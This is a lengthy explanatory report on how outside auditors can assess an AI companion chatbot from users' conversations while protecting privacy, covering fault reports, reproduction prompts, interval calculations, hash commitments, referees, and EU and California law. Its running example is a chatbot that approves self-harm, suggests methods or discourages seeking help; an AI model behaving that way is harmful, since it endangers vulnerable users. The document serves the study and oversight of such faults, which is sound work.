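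A restricted annex puts the full quotations in a separate document for a few readers, such as a regulator or a second auditor. These readers can check the evidence and state publicly whether it supports the findings, but everyone else has to trust them. The annex also creates another copy that could leak. If the purpose is to protect users from the developer, the developer cannot be one of the readers, even though other kinds of audit often include a private report to the company.

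Before publishing a draft, an auditor can test whether it identifies anyone. Lermen and colleagues suggest checking, before a dataset is released, whether language models could identify anyone in it, and the same check would suit a case description. The auditor would give the draft to a model with web access, ask whom it describes, and remove whatever led to a correct answer. The model should run on the auditor's own computer, though its web searches could still reveal details from the draft.

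To test whether the developer could identify the user, the auditor would also have to search the original conversations using text from the draft and check whether the conversation it describes ranks first. The auditor should run this search on a copy outside the developer's control, because a search on the developer's server would show the company which words to search for.

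## How can a developer fix or dispute a finding without seeing the transcript?

A developer can often fix a fault without reading any user's conversation if the auditor describes the fault precisely and supplies new prompts that reproduce it. Disputes are harder to settle because, if the developer thinks the auditor misread the conversations, someone else has to read them again.

### What the report needs to contain

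Reports on AI faults follow no common format. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for collecting them. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while a form from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has 53. Most ask only for the model's name or leave other details to a free-text box. Developers told the researchers they also need the model's version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. Brundage and colleagues found similar inconsistency in published audits, even among those of the same developer.

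Other proposals would fill some of these gaps. *Frontier Lag* (2026) recommends that academic papers state the exact model version tested and, where applicable, whether its reasoning mode was on. Its minimum requirements would add about two sentences to a paper. A checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers prompts, scoring, access conditions and uncertainty.

For the companion chatbot, a usable report might contain the following:

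| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifiers of the model and its safety filter |
| Conditions | Consumer app, stored memory on, reasoning mode off |
| Definition of the fault | The user mentions wanting to self-harm, and the reply approves, suggests a method or discourages the user from seeking help |
| Rate | 12 of 40,000 randomly sampled users, or 3 per 10,000 (95% interval 1.6 to 5.2) |
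| Severity | Possible serious injury or death; about 3,000 people affected if the app has ten million users |
| Judging | Software selected 400 users' conversations; two people read each one separately, and a third settled disagreements |

The severity entry covers both the individual and the population because a fault can be minor for one person and serious across millions. Longpre and colleagues added separate ratings for each to their form for this reason. The rate should be a number, because their sample report describes a fault's prevalence only as "uncommon", which wouldn't help a developer decide how urgently to act.

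The definition of a flaw often causes the most argument. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, so what counts depends largely on the developer's own documentation. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of this approach at DEF CON, a hacking conference. One participant showed that OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The documentation had seemed to support that use, so the organisers changed it to rule legal advice out. A disclaimer like this would not fix a chatbot that encourages self-harm, so the auditor should define the flaw by what the chatbot does to the user, regardless of the documentation.

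### Calculating the rate

To get the 95% interval around the estimate of 3 per 10,000, the auditor works out which true rates could plausibly have produced 12 cases:

1. The lower limit is the rate at which a sample this size would contain 12 or more cases only 2.5% of the time. That rate would produce 6.2 cases on average.
2. The upper limit is the rate at which a sample would contain 12 or fewer cases only 2.5% of the time. That rate would produce 21.0 cases on average.
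3. Dividing both numbers by 40,000 gives an interval of about 1.6 to 5.2 per 10,000.

A simpler textbook formula, 12 ± 1.96√12, gives 1.3 to 4.7 per 10,000. It assumes the uncertainty is the same in both directions, which is a poor approximation for rare events. The report should name the method so the developer can repeat the calculation.

Neither interval allows for mistakes in classification. Let q be the share of users the auditor flagged, s the share of truly harmed users the method catches, and f the share of unharmed users it flags by mistake. The corrected rate is:

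(q − f) / (s − f)

If the method catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags one unharmed user in 10,000, the corrected rate is about 2.5 per 10,000. If it catches half of real cases and wrongly flags nobody, the rate is 6 per 10,000, which is outside the original interval. A developer can't tell which rate is closer to the truth unless the auditor reports estimates of s and f.

### New prompts that trigger the same fault

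The main substitute for a transcript is a set of new prompts that make the chatbot fail in the same way. The auditor should write them from the definition of the fault, because an edited version of a real user's messages might still contain something the developer could search for.

Suppose the chatbot gives a harmful reply to nine of the auditor's 300 test prompts. Because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, the auditor runs each of the nine another 100 times and finds 180 harmful replies out of 900, or 20%. The auditor leaves the first run out of this rate because the nine prompts were chosen for producing harmful replies in that run. The developer receives the prompts, the settings and the rate for each prompt.

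A developer who isn't told how often a fault occurs might wrongly conclude that it does not exist. If a prompt produces a harmful reply 10% of the time, someone who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing no harmful reply. With 30 tries, the chance falls to about 4%.

The 20% applies only to these nine prompts and doesn't measure how often users encounter the fault. The two figures need separate labels, or a journalist may report that the chatbot encourages one user in five to self-harm.

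The developer can use the same prompts to test a fix. If 900 new replies are all harmless, the remaining failure rate on those prompts is probably below about 0.3%. The auditor then needs to try similar prompts that the developer has not seen. Cattell and colleagues also recommend keeping the evidence behind every accepted report and repeating the test periodically, because a fault can return in a later version.

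The form from Longpre and colleagues lets the reporter enter a session identifier, which the developer can use to retrieve a conversation from its logs. Several developers wanted this to be easier, for example through an automatically generated link. This is harmless for the auditor's own tests, but an identifier for a user's conversation would give the developer the transcript, so the auditor should fill in the field only for tests.

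### Faults that new prompts cannot reproduce

Short prompts may not reproduce a fault that develops over months. The chat histories that Moore and colleagues studied averaged about 20,600 messages each, too long for anyone to write a convincing replacement quickly. A language model could play the user, but simulated conversations may not resemble real ones.

Stored memory causes a similar difficulty. A chatbot may have saved a note months earlier that the user dislikes being told to see a doctor, and that note may affect every later reply. The auditor could describe the kind of note, and the developer could add similar ones to test accounts. However, a conversation log may not show what the memory contained when the chatbot gave the harmful reply.

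The developer may also have changed the model since the conversation took place. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of an online service usually can't see which version they are using, and that a fault can't be reproduced once the developer has fixed it. If an attempt to reproduce a fault fails, the auditor may have been wrong, the developer may have already fixed the fault, or the new prompts may lack something the real conversation had.

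A secure enclave might help distinguish these explanations. If it held the original version of the model, the auditor could replay the real conversation there and remove parts of it until the harmful reply stopped appearing. The auditor could then write artificial text containing only the elements needed to trigger that reply. No auditor appears to have done this with users' conversations.

If nothing reproduces the fault, the auditor should say so in the report. The developer can still look for a cause using facts such as the length of the conversations and whether memory was on.

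### Telling the developer before the public

Security researchers who find a weakness in software usually tell its maker privately and allow time for a repair before publishing, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Cattell and colleagues cite researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data, told OpenAI, and waited the standard 90 days before publishing. Ninety days is a long time when a chatbot is encouraging people to self-harm, so the auditor should hand over the replacement prompts as soon as they work reliably.

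If a small company built the chatbot on a large developer's model, both companies may need the details of a finding. The form from Longpre and colleagues lets someone send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. At the workshop on outside evaluations that Stanford HAI summarised, Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University stressed that the people who discover a problem need to coordinate with those who can fix it.

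Longpre and colleagues propose giving developers the full technical report and giving incident databases only public information. But when a finding is based on users' conversations, the full evidence has to go to someone other than the developer.

Child safety experts advised Longpre and colleagues on handling sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess. They recommended sending the evidence to the proper authorities and a separate report without it to the flaw-reporting system. An auditor could similarly send transcripts to a referee and the report and prompts to the developer.

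### The developer's objection and the auditor's reply

A developer can fairly object to answering an accusation without seeing the evidence. The user may have been writing fiction, and the adjudicators at DEF CON found that whether a reply was harmful sometimes depended on the user's state of mind. They also spot-checked reports and found several whose arguments contradicted the submitted data. Cattell and colleagues warn that a report can look damning without revealing a real flaw, which damages trust in a system that works. Developers also struggle to judge an auditor's competence. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the Stanford workshop that there was no clear framework for judging which outside evaluators were trustworthy, or in what areas. Newspapers might report that the chatbot had harmed 3,000 people before anyone found a mistake in the finding.

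The auditor can reply that a developer with the transcripts would be judging its own case. The developer already controls the model, the logs and often the auditor's access. Cattell and colleagues warn that developers may reject valid reports on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot check, and argue that a developer should not have sole authority over whether a flaw exists. Deb Raji, an AI auditor and researcher, told the same workshop that auditors lack protection against retaliation. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that none of seven major developers comprehensively protected outside researchers, though OpenAI and Anthropic extended some protections after seeing the work or after its release. Users, who have accused nobody, could also suffer if the company read their conversations. A developer that doubts the finding can run the replacement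 prompts itself.

This last argument fails when no replacement prompts work, because the developer then cannot test the claim. That gives the developer a strong case for an independent check, though not necessarily for seeing the transcripts.

### A second auditor

A second auditor can reread some of the conversations without knowing how the first auditor classified them. Anthropic uses outside checkers for a different kind of finding, the security weaknesses its Claude models find in open-source software. Six security firms try to reproduce many of these findings. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic, they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Auditors would probably agree less often about conversations, because a software bug is usually easier to reproduce than a judgement about whether a chatbot encouraged someone.

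In the companion chatbot audit, human readers judged 12 of the 400 users' conversations harmful and the other 388 harmless. The second auditor could read those 12 mixed with 88 chosen at random from the 388. If it judged three of the 12 harmless, the rate would fall from 3 to 2.25 per 10,000. But if it also judged two of the 88 harmful, about nine of the 388 would probably be harmful, and the rate would instead rise to roughly 4.5 per 10,000. A developer that demands a second reading may therefore end up with a worse result.

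Rereading a random sample is a poor way to check the conversations of the 39,600 users whom the software did not select. If the second auditor read 1,000 of those users' conversations and found no harm, the true rate among them could still be as high as about 30 per 10,000, ten times the reported rate. A better check would be to add artificial harmful conversations to the data and measure how many the software catches.

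Neither the first auditor nor the developer should choose the sample. Users lose some privacy with each extra reader, so the second auditor should read only as many conversations as the dispute requires.

### A referee

If the second reading does not settle the dispute, the parties need an adjudicator whose decision they have agreed to accept. Cattell and colleagues propose a standing panel of independent adjudicators. Under their proposal, the developer first checks whether the evidence supports the report, then decides whether the behaviour falls within the model's stated scope and violates its intent. If the developer rejects the report at either stage, the reporter can appeal to the panel.

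The panel can ask the developer for private data that might refute the report. It then decides with the developer whether the reporter may see that data. For the companion chatbot, the panel would also need to read the auditor's transcripts and withhold them from the developer.

At the DEF CON trial in August 2024, representatives of OLMo's own safety programme staffed the panel and volunteers helped participants make their case, according to McGregor and colleagues. The trial therefore did not test an independent panel, although Longpre and colleagues describe the panel as independent. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the panel awarded $7,400.

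The trial did show that a referee would need both the full transcripts and access to the system's settings. The software recorded every prompt and response, so participants could not mislead the panel by showing only the failures. The panel rejected many reports because they showed a single failure instead of a systematic one. It also discovered a setup error that participants could not see. When the safety filter detected a harmful request, it asked the model again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the reply. A referee who read only the transcripts would not have found this error.

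The panel consulted specialists, including legal experts, on some reports. A dispute about self-harm would require a clinician. The parties should agree beforehand on how the referee will decide and by when. *EvalCards* (2025) recommends that developers publish their criteria and deadlines for reviewing challenges. The referee could explain its decision publicly without quoting the transcript.

### Sealing the evidence with a hash

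A referee who opens the evidence months later has to know that the auditor hasn't altered it since the developer objected. The auditor can prove this with a salted hash commitment:

1. The auditor saves the record, m, in a fixed file format. It contains the conversation, the auditor's classification and the reasons for it.
2. The auditor generates a long random number, r, called the salt, and keeps it secret.
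3. The auditor computes c = H(r ‖ m), where ‖ means joining the two together and H is a standard hash function.
4. The auditor publishes c, or gives it to the developer, before any dispute begins.
5. If the developer disputes the finding, the auditor gives r and m to the referee alone.
6. The referee computes the hash again. If it matches c, the record has not changed.

Like the commitment in a zero-knowledge proof, c reveals nothing about the record and prevents the auditor from later substituting a different one. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) calls these properties hiding and binding.

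The salt is essential because the developer probably has its own copy of the conversation. If the auditor published an unsalted hash, the developer could hash everything in its logs, perhaps within hours, and find the match. A salt prevents this by adding a random number too long to guess. Each record needs its own salt, so that opening one record does not help anyone identify the others.

The match shows that the record has not changed since the commitment, not that it was ever genuine. An auditor who invented a conversation could commit to it in exactly the same way. If the records came from the developer's logs, the two sides could guard against this when the auditor receives them:

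1. They compute a salted hash of each of the 40,000 users' records.
2. They combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until only one hash remains. Both sides sign it.
3. In a dispute, the auditor shows the referee one record, its salt and the 16 other hashes needed to recalculate the signed one.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) explains that this structure, called a Merkle tree, lets someone check one entry without seeing the rest. The referee could confirm that the developer had supplied the disputed record, and the developer would not learn which record it was. This would not work for donated chats, because a donor could have edited the file before sending it. No AI audit appears to have sealed users' conversations in either way.

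Anthropic uses hash commitments for the software weaknesses its models find. At the start of November 2026, its public ledger had 7,349 entries. Each begins as little more than a hash and a date, and Anthropic reveals the details in stages as it notifies the software's maintainers and the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay in the ledger. Anthropic warns that an entry's date comes from its own records and may be earlier than the date it computed the hash.

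An auditor in a dispute would need better evidence of the date. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls for a trusted authority to issue a timestamp before any challenge. The auditor could send the authority only the hash, so the authority would learn nothing about the user.

The auditor has to keep the record and the salt until the dispute deadline passes, since nobody can reconstruct a conversation from its hash alone. After that, the auditor can destroy both. The published hash would then be useless for identifying the user, but nobody could use it to reopen the case.

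## What does the law let an auditor hold, share and withhold?

An auditor may have to keep evidence even after a dispute is over. From 2029, a California statute will require some AI auditors to keep the material behind their results for ten years. European data protection law, by contrast, allows anyone who holds records about identifiable people to keep them only as long as the purpose requires. Both rules could apply to an audit of a chatbot with users in both places.

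The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, protects the person a record describes. California's new statute governs how auditors deal with the companies they audit, but has no rule about the users whose conversations an auditor might read.

### Controller or processor

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use people's data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A developer that runs its own chatbot is normally the controller of the logs. The auditor can be either, depending on who decides why and how the audit uses the data.

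If the developer hires the auditor, picks the questions and dictates the method, the auditor is a processor. It must follow the developer's instructions and, when the work ends, delete or return the records, as the developer chooses. It has almost no legal basis for withholding a transcript from the developer. To withhold its notes on the companion chatbot's 12 harmful conversations, the auditor needs to be a controller, with its own purpose and choice of method. Calling the auditor "independent" in the contract does not make it a controller if the developer still makes the decisions.

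The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of Europe's data protection regulators, gives an example of each role. A retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis and decides what the agency does with them, so the agency is a processor. A hospital sends extracts from patient records to a research institute that sets its own aims and takes no instructions, so the institute is acting independently and has to work out its own obligations.

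A controller needs a legal ground for using the data, must answer people who ask to see or erase their records, and generally has 72 hours to tell a regulator about a serious leak. Conversations about self-harm are also likely to count as health data, for which the GDPR requires an additional justification. If users donate their chats, their explicit consent can meet this requirement. For chats from the developer's logs, the auditor needs another justification, such as a research exemption in EU or national law, which a commercial audit firm may struggle to qualify for.

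An auditor that never looks at the data may still have these duties. The EDPB cites an earlier judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a party can be a joint controller of data it has no access to, if it helps decide how and why someone processes them. An auditor that writes a remote query, or a program for a secure enclave, might therefore share responsibility for conversations it never sees.

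### How much data is necessary

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. To count harmful conversations and compare age groups, the auditor of the companion chatbot needs the text, an age band, and a code that links chats by the same person. It does not need names, email addresses or payment details. If software can select 400 users' conversations for closer reading, the auditor would struggle to justify having people read all 40,000.

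A developer could cite the same principle to offer only a single total, but the data also have to be adequate, and a total is not adequate for checking whether software mistook fiction for a threat. Before requesting each item, the auditor should write down which question it will answer, since both a regulator and a reluctant developer may ask.

### Coded comments sent to Deloitte

In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on *EDPS v SRB*, a case that resembles an auditor's situation. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of Banco Popular's collapse in 2017. The board invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, then sent some of the comments to the audit and consulting firm Deloitte with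 codes in place of names.

According to Stalla-Bourdillon's *Between nuance and caution*, Deloitte had no access to the data people gave when they registered, and could not tell whether one person or several had made a comment. The Board kept the codes so it could show, in court if necessary, that it had considered every comment.

Some of the people complained that the Board had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, ruling that the EDPS should have considered whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 4 September 2025 and sent the case back.

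The Court made three points that matter to auditors:

- A person's opinions are so closely linked to the person that a regulator does not need to analyse their content, purpose or effect to establish the connection.
- Coded records are not personal data for everyone in every case. If the coding effectively prevents a recipient from identifying people, the records may not be personal data for that recipient.
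- A controller's duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the controller can identify when it collects them. The Board therefore had to mention Deloitte, whatever Deloitte could or could not work out.

The Court interpreted the regulation that governs EU institutions, but the EDPB applies its reasoning to the GDPR.

### Why the ruling offers auditors little relief

If the auditor of the companion chatbot could not identify any of the 40,000 users, the file could be anonymous for the auditor while remaining personal data for the developer. The developer would keep all its duties, but the GDPR would not apply to the auditor's use of the file, so the auditor could hold the records much more easily.

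However, chat logs will rarely meet that condition. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) notes that the Court's reasoning depended on Deloitte being unable to undo the coding. A chat's contents can identify its author even without a name. The draft guidelines also count methods of identifying someone that an organisation could use only with a third party's help, if it is reasonably likely to use them.

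The EDPB proposes treating data as anonymous if nobody could isolate one person's record, link it with other information about that person, or infer something about them. Data that fail any of these three tests need further analysis. A history of several thousand messages would probably fail at least one, whereas a table of national totals by age group might pass them all.

An auditor's promise not to identify anyone would help less than the auditor might expect. Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom?*, a law firm's commentary on the draft, explains that a legal ban on identifying people creates a presumption that the recipient will not do it. A regulator can rebut that presumption with evidence that the recipient has a poor record of compliance, or would gain more from breaking the law than it would lose. A contractual ban only supplements a legal one. A controller also cannot rely on having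 no motive to identify people, because motives are hard to prove and may change.

In the EDPB's hospital example, the research institute will never return the data, but an auditor usually returns something to the developer. If it returns codes or quotations, the developer can identify the user even though the auditor cannot. The draft guidelines treat a likely transfer between two organisations as relevant to whether data are anonymous, so an auditor who plans to share individual cases with the developer should assume that those cases are personal data.

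Publication widens the audience further. The EDPB cites a judgment in which the Court asked whether investigative journalists, who are better at research than ordinary readers, could identify the person described in an EU press release. An audit report about a chatbot that encouraged self-harm would attract such journalists. An auditor should therefore consider whether an investigative journalist, not just a casual reader, could identify the user from a case description.

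### A proposed change to the definition

The European Commission has proposed writing a version of this reasoning into the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the wording quoted by National Law Review, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

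The last part would matter most to an auditor. An auditor who could not identify the 12 users might be able to send their codes to the developer without the GDPR applying to the auditor, even though the developer could look up every account in seconds. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that the proposal went beyond the 2025 judgment and risked narrowing the law's protection.

The EU's member states took a different approach in their negotiating position of 21 October 2026, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the Council would keep the current definition of personal data and add an Article 25a to clarify when coded data are personal. The firm thinks this reflects the judgment and the EDPB's draft.

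The privacy group noyb reads the Council's text very differently. It says that user IDs and similar codes would regularly fall outside the GDPR and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data were personal, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. If noyb is right, a developer might argue that chat logs labelled only with such codes need little protection when it shares them.

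Neither version is law. *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), published by the Turkish law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin on 24 November, explains that negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position. The EDPB's guidelines were still a draft when their consultation closed on 30 October. Until these texts are final, an auditor has to work from the existing definition and the Court's judgment.

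Two other parts of the Council's position could affect audits. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes a common definition of scientific research, with some exemptions for research organisations, which might help academic auditors more than commercial ones. Lewis Silkin reports that organisations would have to report a leak only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. A leak of conversations about self-harm would surely meet that threshold.

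### Audits and research under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives outside auditors and researchers access to the largest online services. Article 37 requires those services to pay for an independent audit every year. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data to study risks to society, and a more detailed regulation on those requests took effect in October 2025.

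| | Annual auditor | Approved researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outsider | The company | A national regulator, which checks that the researcher is independent of commercial interests |
| What the outsider can see | All data relevant to the audit, and the company's premises | Data necessary for the approved project |
| Duty of secrecy | Professional secrecy, which continues after the audit | Security and confidentiality conditions attached to the request |
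| Who publishes | The company publishes the auditor's report | The researchers publish their results free of charge |
| How secrets stay out of the published version | The company may remove confidential information about itself or its users, but must send regulators the full report and its reasons | The company may ask the regulator to change a request that threatens its trade secrets or security |

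An auditor gets broader access than a researcher but less control over publication, because the company controls the published version. The Act handles this problem better than most voluntary agreements do, because a regulator receives the full text and can compare it with the published version. The Act also allows material to be removed to protect users' confidential information, a reason missing from the published lists in OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators.

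These rules apply only to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has formally designated. The audit of a designated search engine covers its AI-written answers. A companion chatbot that talks to each user privately is not obviously a search engine or a platform for sharing content with the public, so the auditor in the example probably could not rely on either article, even if the chatbot had millions of users.

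### California's AB 1405

AB 1405 became law in California on 9 September 2026. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

The definition of a covered audit includes only assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An AI auditor is someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. A firm that checks whether a chatbot company follows California's safety rules would probably need to register, but a university team that decides on its own to measure how often the chatbot encourages self-harm probably would not.

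Three provisions affect who gets to see the evidence:

- The auditor must give the audited company a report with the results and "any documentation necessary to demonstrate the basis of those results".
- The auditor must keep that documentation for at least ten years.
- If someone reports an auditor for breaking the rules, the state agency may investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs.

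The duty to hand over documentation could make it very hard for an auditor to withhold transcripts. A developer could argue that only the 12 conversations show the basis for a finding about 12 users. The auditor could reply that its definition of harm, its counts, its error rates and a set of prompts that reproduce the fault are enough. The statute does not define "necessary", and no court has interpreted it yet. Until one does, an auditor should agree in the contract what the documentation will contain.

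Licensed accountants may be able to withhold more than other auditors. The statute treats their reports as compliant if the reports cover the required subjects and follow the accounting profession's standards. An accounting firm might therefore argue that it can withhold its working papers, although the ten-year rule still applies.

That rule also conflicts with the plan to destroy the conversations after a dispute. An auditor who finishes a covered audit in June 2029 would have to keep the evidence until at least June 2039. If the sample included people in Europe, the auditor would need a justification other than the Californian statute for keeping the evidence that long, because the GDPR recognises only legal obligations under EU or member state law. Encrypting the file and giving the key to someone else would reduce the danger to users without breaking the duty to keep it.

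The law also requires the auditor to describe gaps in the evidence and access it received, so if a company refuses to open its logs, the auditor must report the refusal. But the auditor owes the report only to the company, and the statute doesn't require anyone to publish it.

### The confidentiality clause that disappeared

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) describes the bill's original secrecy rule. An auditor could disclose confidential information about the audited company only with the company's written permission or in listed circumstances, which included a subpoena, a regulator's inquiry, a lawsuit brought by the company, peer review and the sale of the auditor's business.

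The enacted text has no such clause, so what an auditor may publish depends largely on its contract with the company. A company with more bargaining power can set stricter terms than the legislature once considered. The dropped clause would have done little for users anyway. It protected information about the company, and it would have let an auditor pass records to a firm interested in buying its business if both signed a non-disclosure agreement.

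AB 1405 does not require any company to accept an audit. In April 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed three other bills that would have required audits, including SB 243, on companion chatbots. In July 2026, the committee's analysis of another bill, *SB 813* (2026), stated that California still had not enacted a requirement for independent AI audits.

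### Standards that could fill the gap

The version of SB 813 that the committee considered on 1 July 2026 would create a state commission to write standards for AI audits. The commission would set a minimum standard for compliance with state law and a stricter one for companies that want to show they do more. It would also write procedures for suspending auditors, and an auditor that failed to keep adequate documentation could lose its registration.

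The committee's summary of the bill lists no rule about confidentiality or user data. But the more demanding standard would have to cover how a system performs "in operation", including whether it needs continued monitoring after release, and an auditor could hardly assess that without some record of real use. The commission would be well suited to decide how much of that record an auditor may copy, and whether the developer may demand the copy back.

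The same analysis quotes legislation that Anthropic proposed in June 2026. Developers of the most advanced models would have to engage an independent evaluator, give it their unredacted risk reports and answer its reasonable questions. The evaluator would publish a review, including its opinion on whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. It could not copy, retain or disclose confidential information, but would otherwise be largely free to publish, including about the developer's conduct during the review.

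This restricts publication less than the contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought later in the year. However, a ban on retaining confidential information would be hard to reconcile with AB 1405's ten-year rule, since that information may be the evidence for a finding. Anthropic's examples of confidential information are intellectual property, national security matters and technical or financial details of the model. They do not include users' conversations.

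### Court orders reach whoever has the records

A contract cannot shield records from a court order to produce them. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a 2025 order required the company only to preserve deleted chats. But in November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing information that identified users. A district judge upheld the November order in January 2026.

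OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations relevant to the case, objecting that almost all of the sample had nothing to do with the dispute. The judges considered users' privacy but found that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting who could read the logs protected it enough. The users were not parties to the case, and most presumably never knew that their conversations might be in the sample.

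The publishers went to OpenAI because it had the logs. If an auditor or a neutral archive held a useful copy, a litigant could seek an order against that holder instead. Litigants might even prefer the auditor's copy. A family suing the maker of the companion chatbot would rather have the 12 conversations that an expert had classified as harmful than millions of unsorted ones. The developer's lawyers might want the same file to attack the auditor's methods, and could use a lawsuit to get the transcripts that the auditor had refused to share.

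An auditor can prepare for legal demands for its records by collecting less and deleting what it has no duty to keep, but it cannot delete records once it expects a lawsuit to require them. Having a separate body hold users' names also helps, although a litigant could then pursue that body. An auditor should not promise users that it will never share their conversations, because it cannot guarantee this. It can realistically promise to share them only if the law compels it to, and to tell users first if it is allowed to.

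### When a user seems to be in danger

An auditor reading chat logs may come across someone who appears to be planning suicide or an attack on someone else. The law generally permits a warning, but is much less clear about who has to give one.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts what companies that offer communication services to the public may disclose. An exception permits, but does not require, a company to disclose information to a government body when it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The Act dates from 1986, and it is uncertain how it applies to chatbots, let alone to an auditor reading their logs.

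Federal law imposes no general duty on an auditor to report that a stranger may harm themselves. States do require certain professionals to report some things, especially child abuse, so a psychologist on the audit team might have to report something that a programmer need not. An audit plan should therefore establish who will read the conversations and what duties they have under the law where they work.

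The GDPR allows the use of personal data to protect someone's vital interests. For health data, this ground applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and someone who is distressed but can answer a message may still be able to. National laws on emergencies and professional secrecy also vary.

The auditor of the companion chatbot has a more practical problem. It has only codes for users, so to get help to one, it would have to reveal that user to the developer. The auditor and developer could reduce the risk to the user by agreeing on a procedure beforehand. A clinician would decide whether the danger was immediate, the auditor would send a single code to a small team at the developer, and the developer would promise not to use it for enforcement. No law discussed here requires such an agreement.

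Whether an emergency call would help depends largely on how old the records are. If the user wrote the message nine months ago and has since chatted about holiday plans, a call would expose them without helping. If the auditor receives conversations in near real time and has no procedure for emergencies, it may have to choose within minutes between a person's safety and its promise of secrecy.

### Whether users know that auditors may read their chats

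*EDPS v SRB* gives users in the EU a fairly strong claim to be told that auditors will receive their data. The duty to inform depends on whom the developer can identify when it collects the data, so the developer must tell users about auditors even if the auditors will see only codes. It has to name the recipients or at least describe their categories. A phrase such as "independent organisations that assess the safety of our service" would tell users far more than "trusted partners".

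A developer that adds auditors to its notice only when an audit begins has a problem with older chats, because users wrote them under a notice that didn't mention auditors. The Court of Justice of the EU has held that the duty to inform people applies before any transfer of their data, so a developer that expects to admit an auditor at some point would do well to mention auditors in its notice now.

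An independent auditor may have to inform the people whose data it holds too, if it can identify them. The GDPR excuses the auditor where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, particularly in research, but the auditor must then protect people in other ways, for example by publishing a notice. Writing to 40,000 users would often take disproportionate effort, and it would require contact details, which the auditor has good reason not to collect.

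The Council's position would relax the duty to inform in some low-risk situations. Reading people's conversations about self-harm is hard to call low-risk, so the change should make little difference to an audit like this one.

California's AB 1405 gives users no right to know that an auditor has read their conversations. The public register will show which firms conduct AI audits, but not whose records they have opened. A user who wants to find out would have to rely on the developer's privacy policy. A partner or child who is mentioned in the chats but has no account and has never seen that policy will probably not find out.
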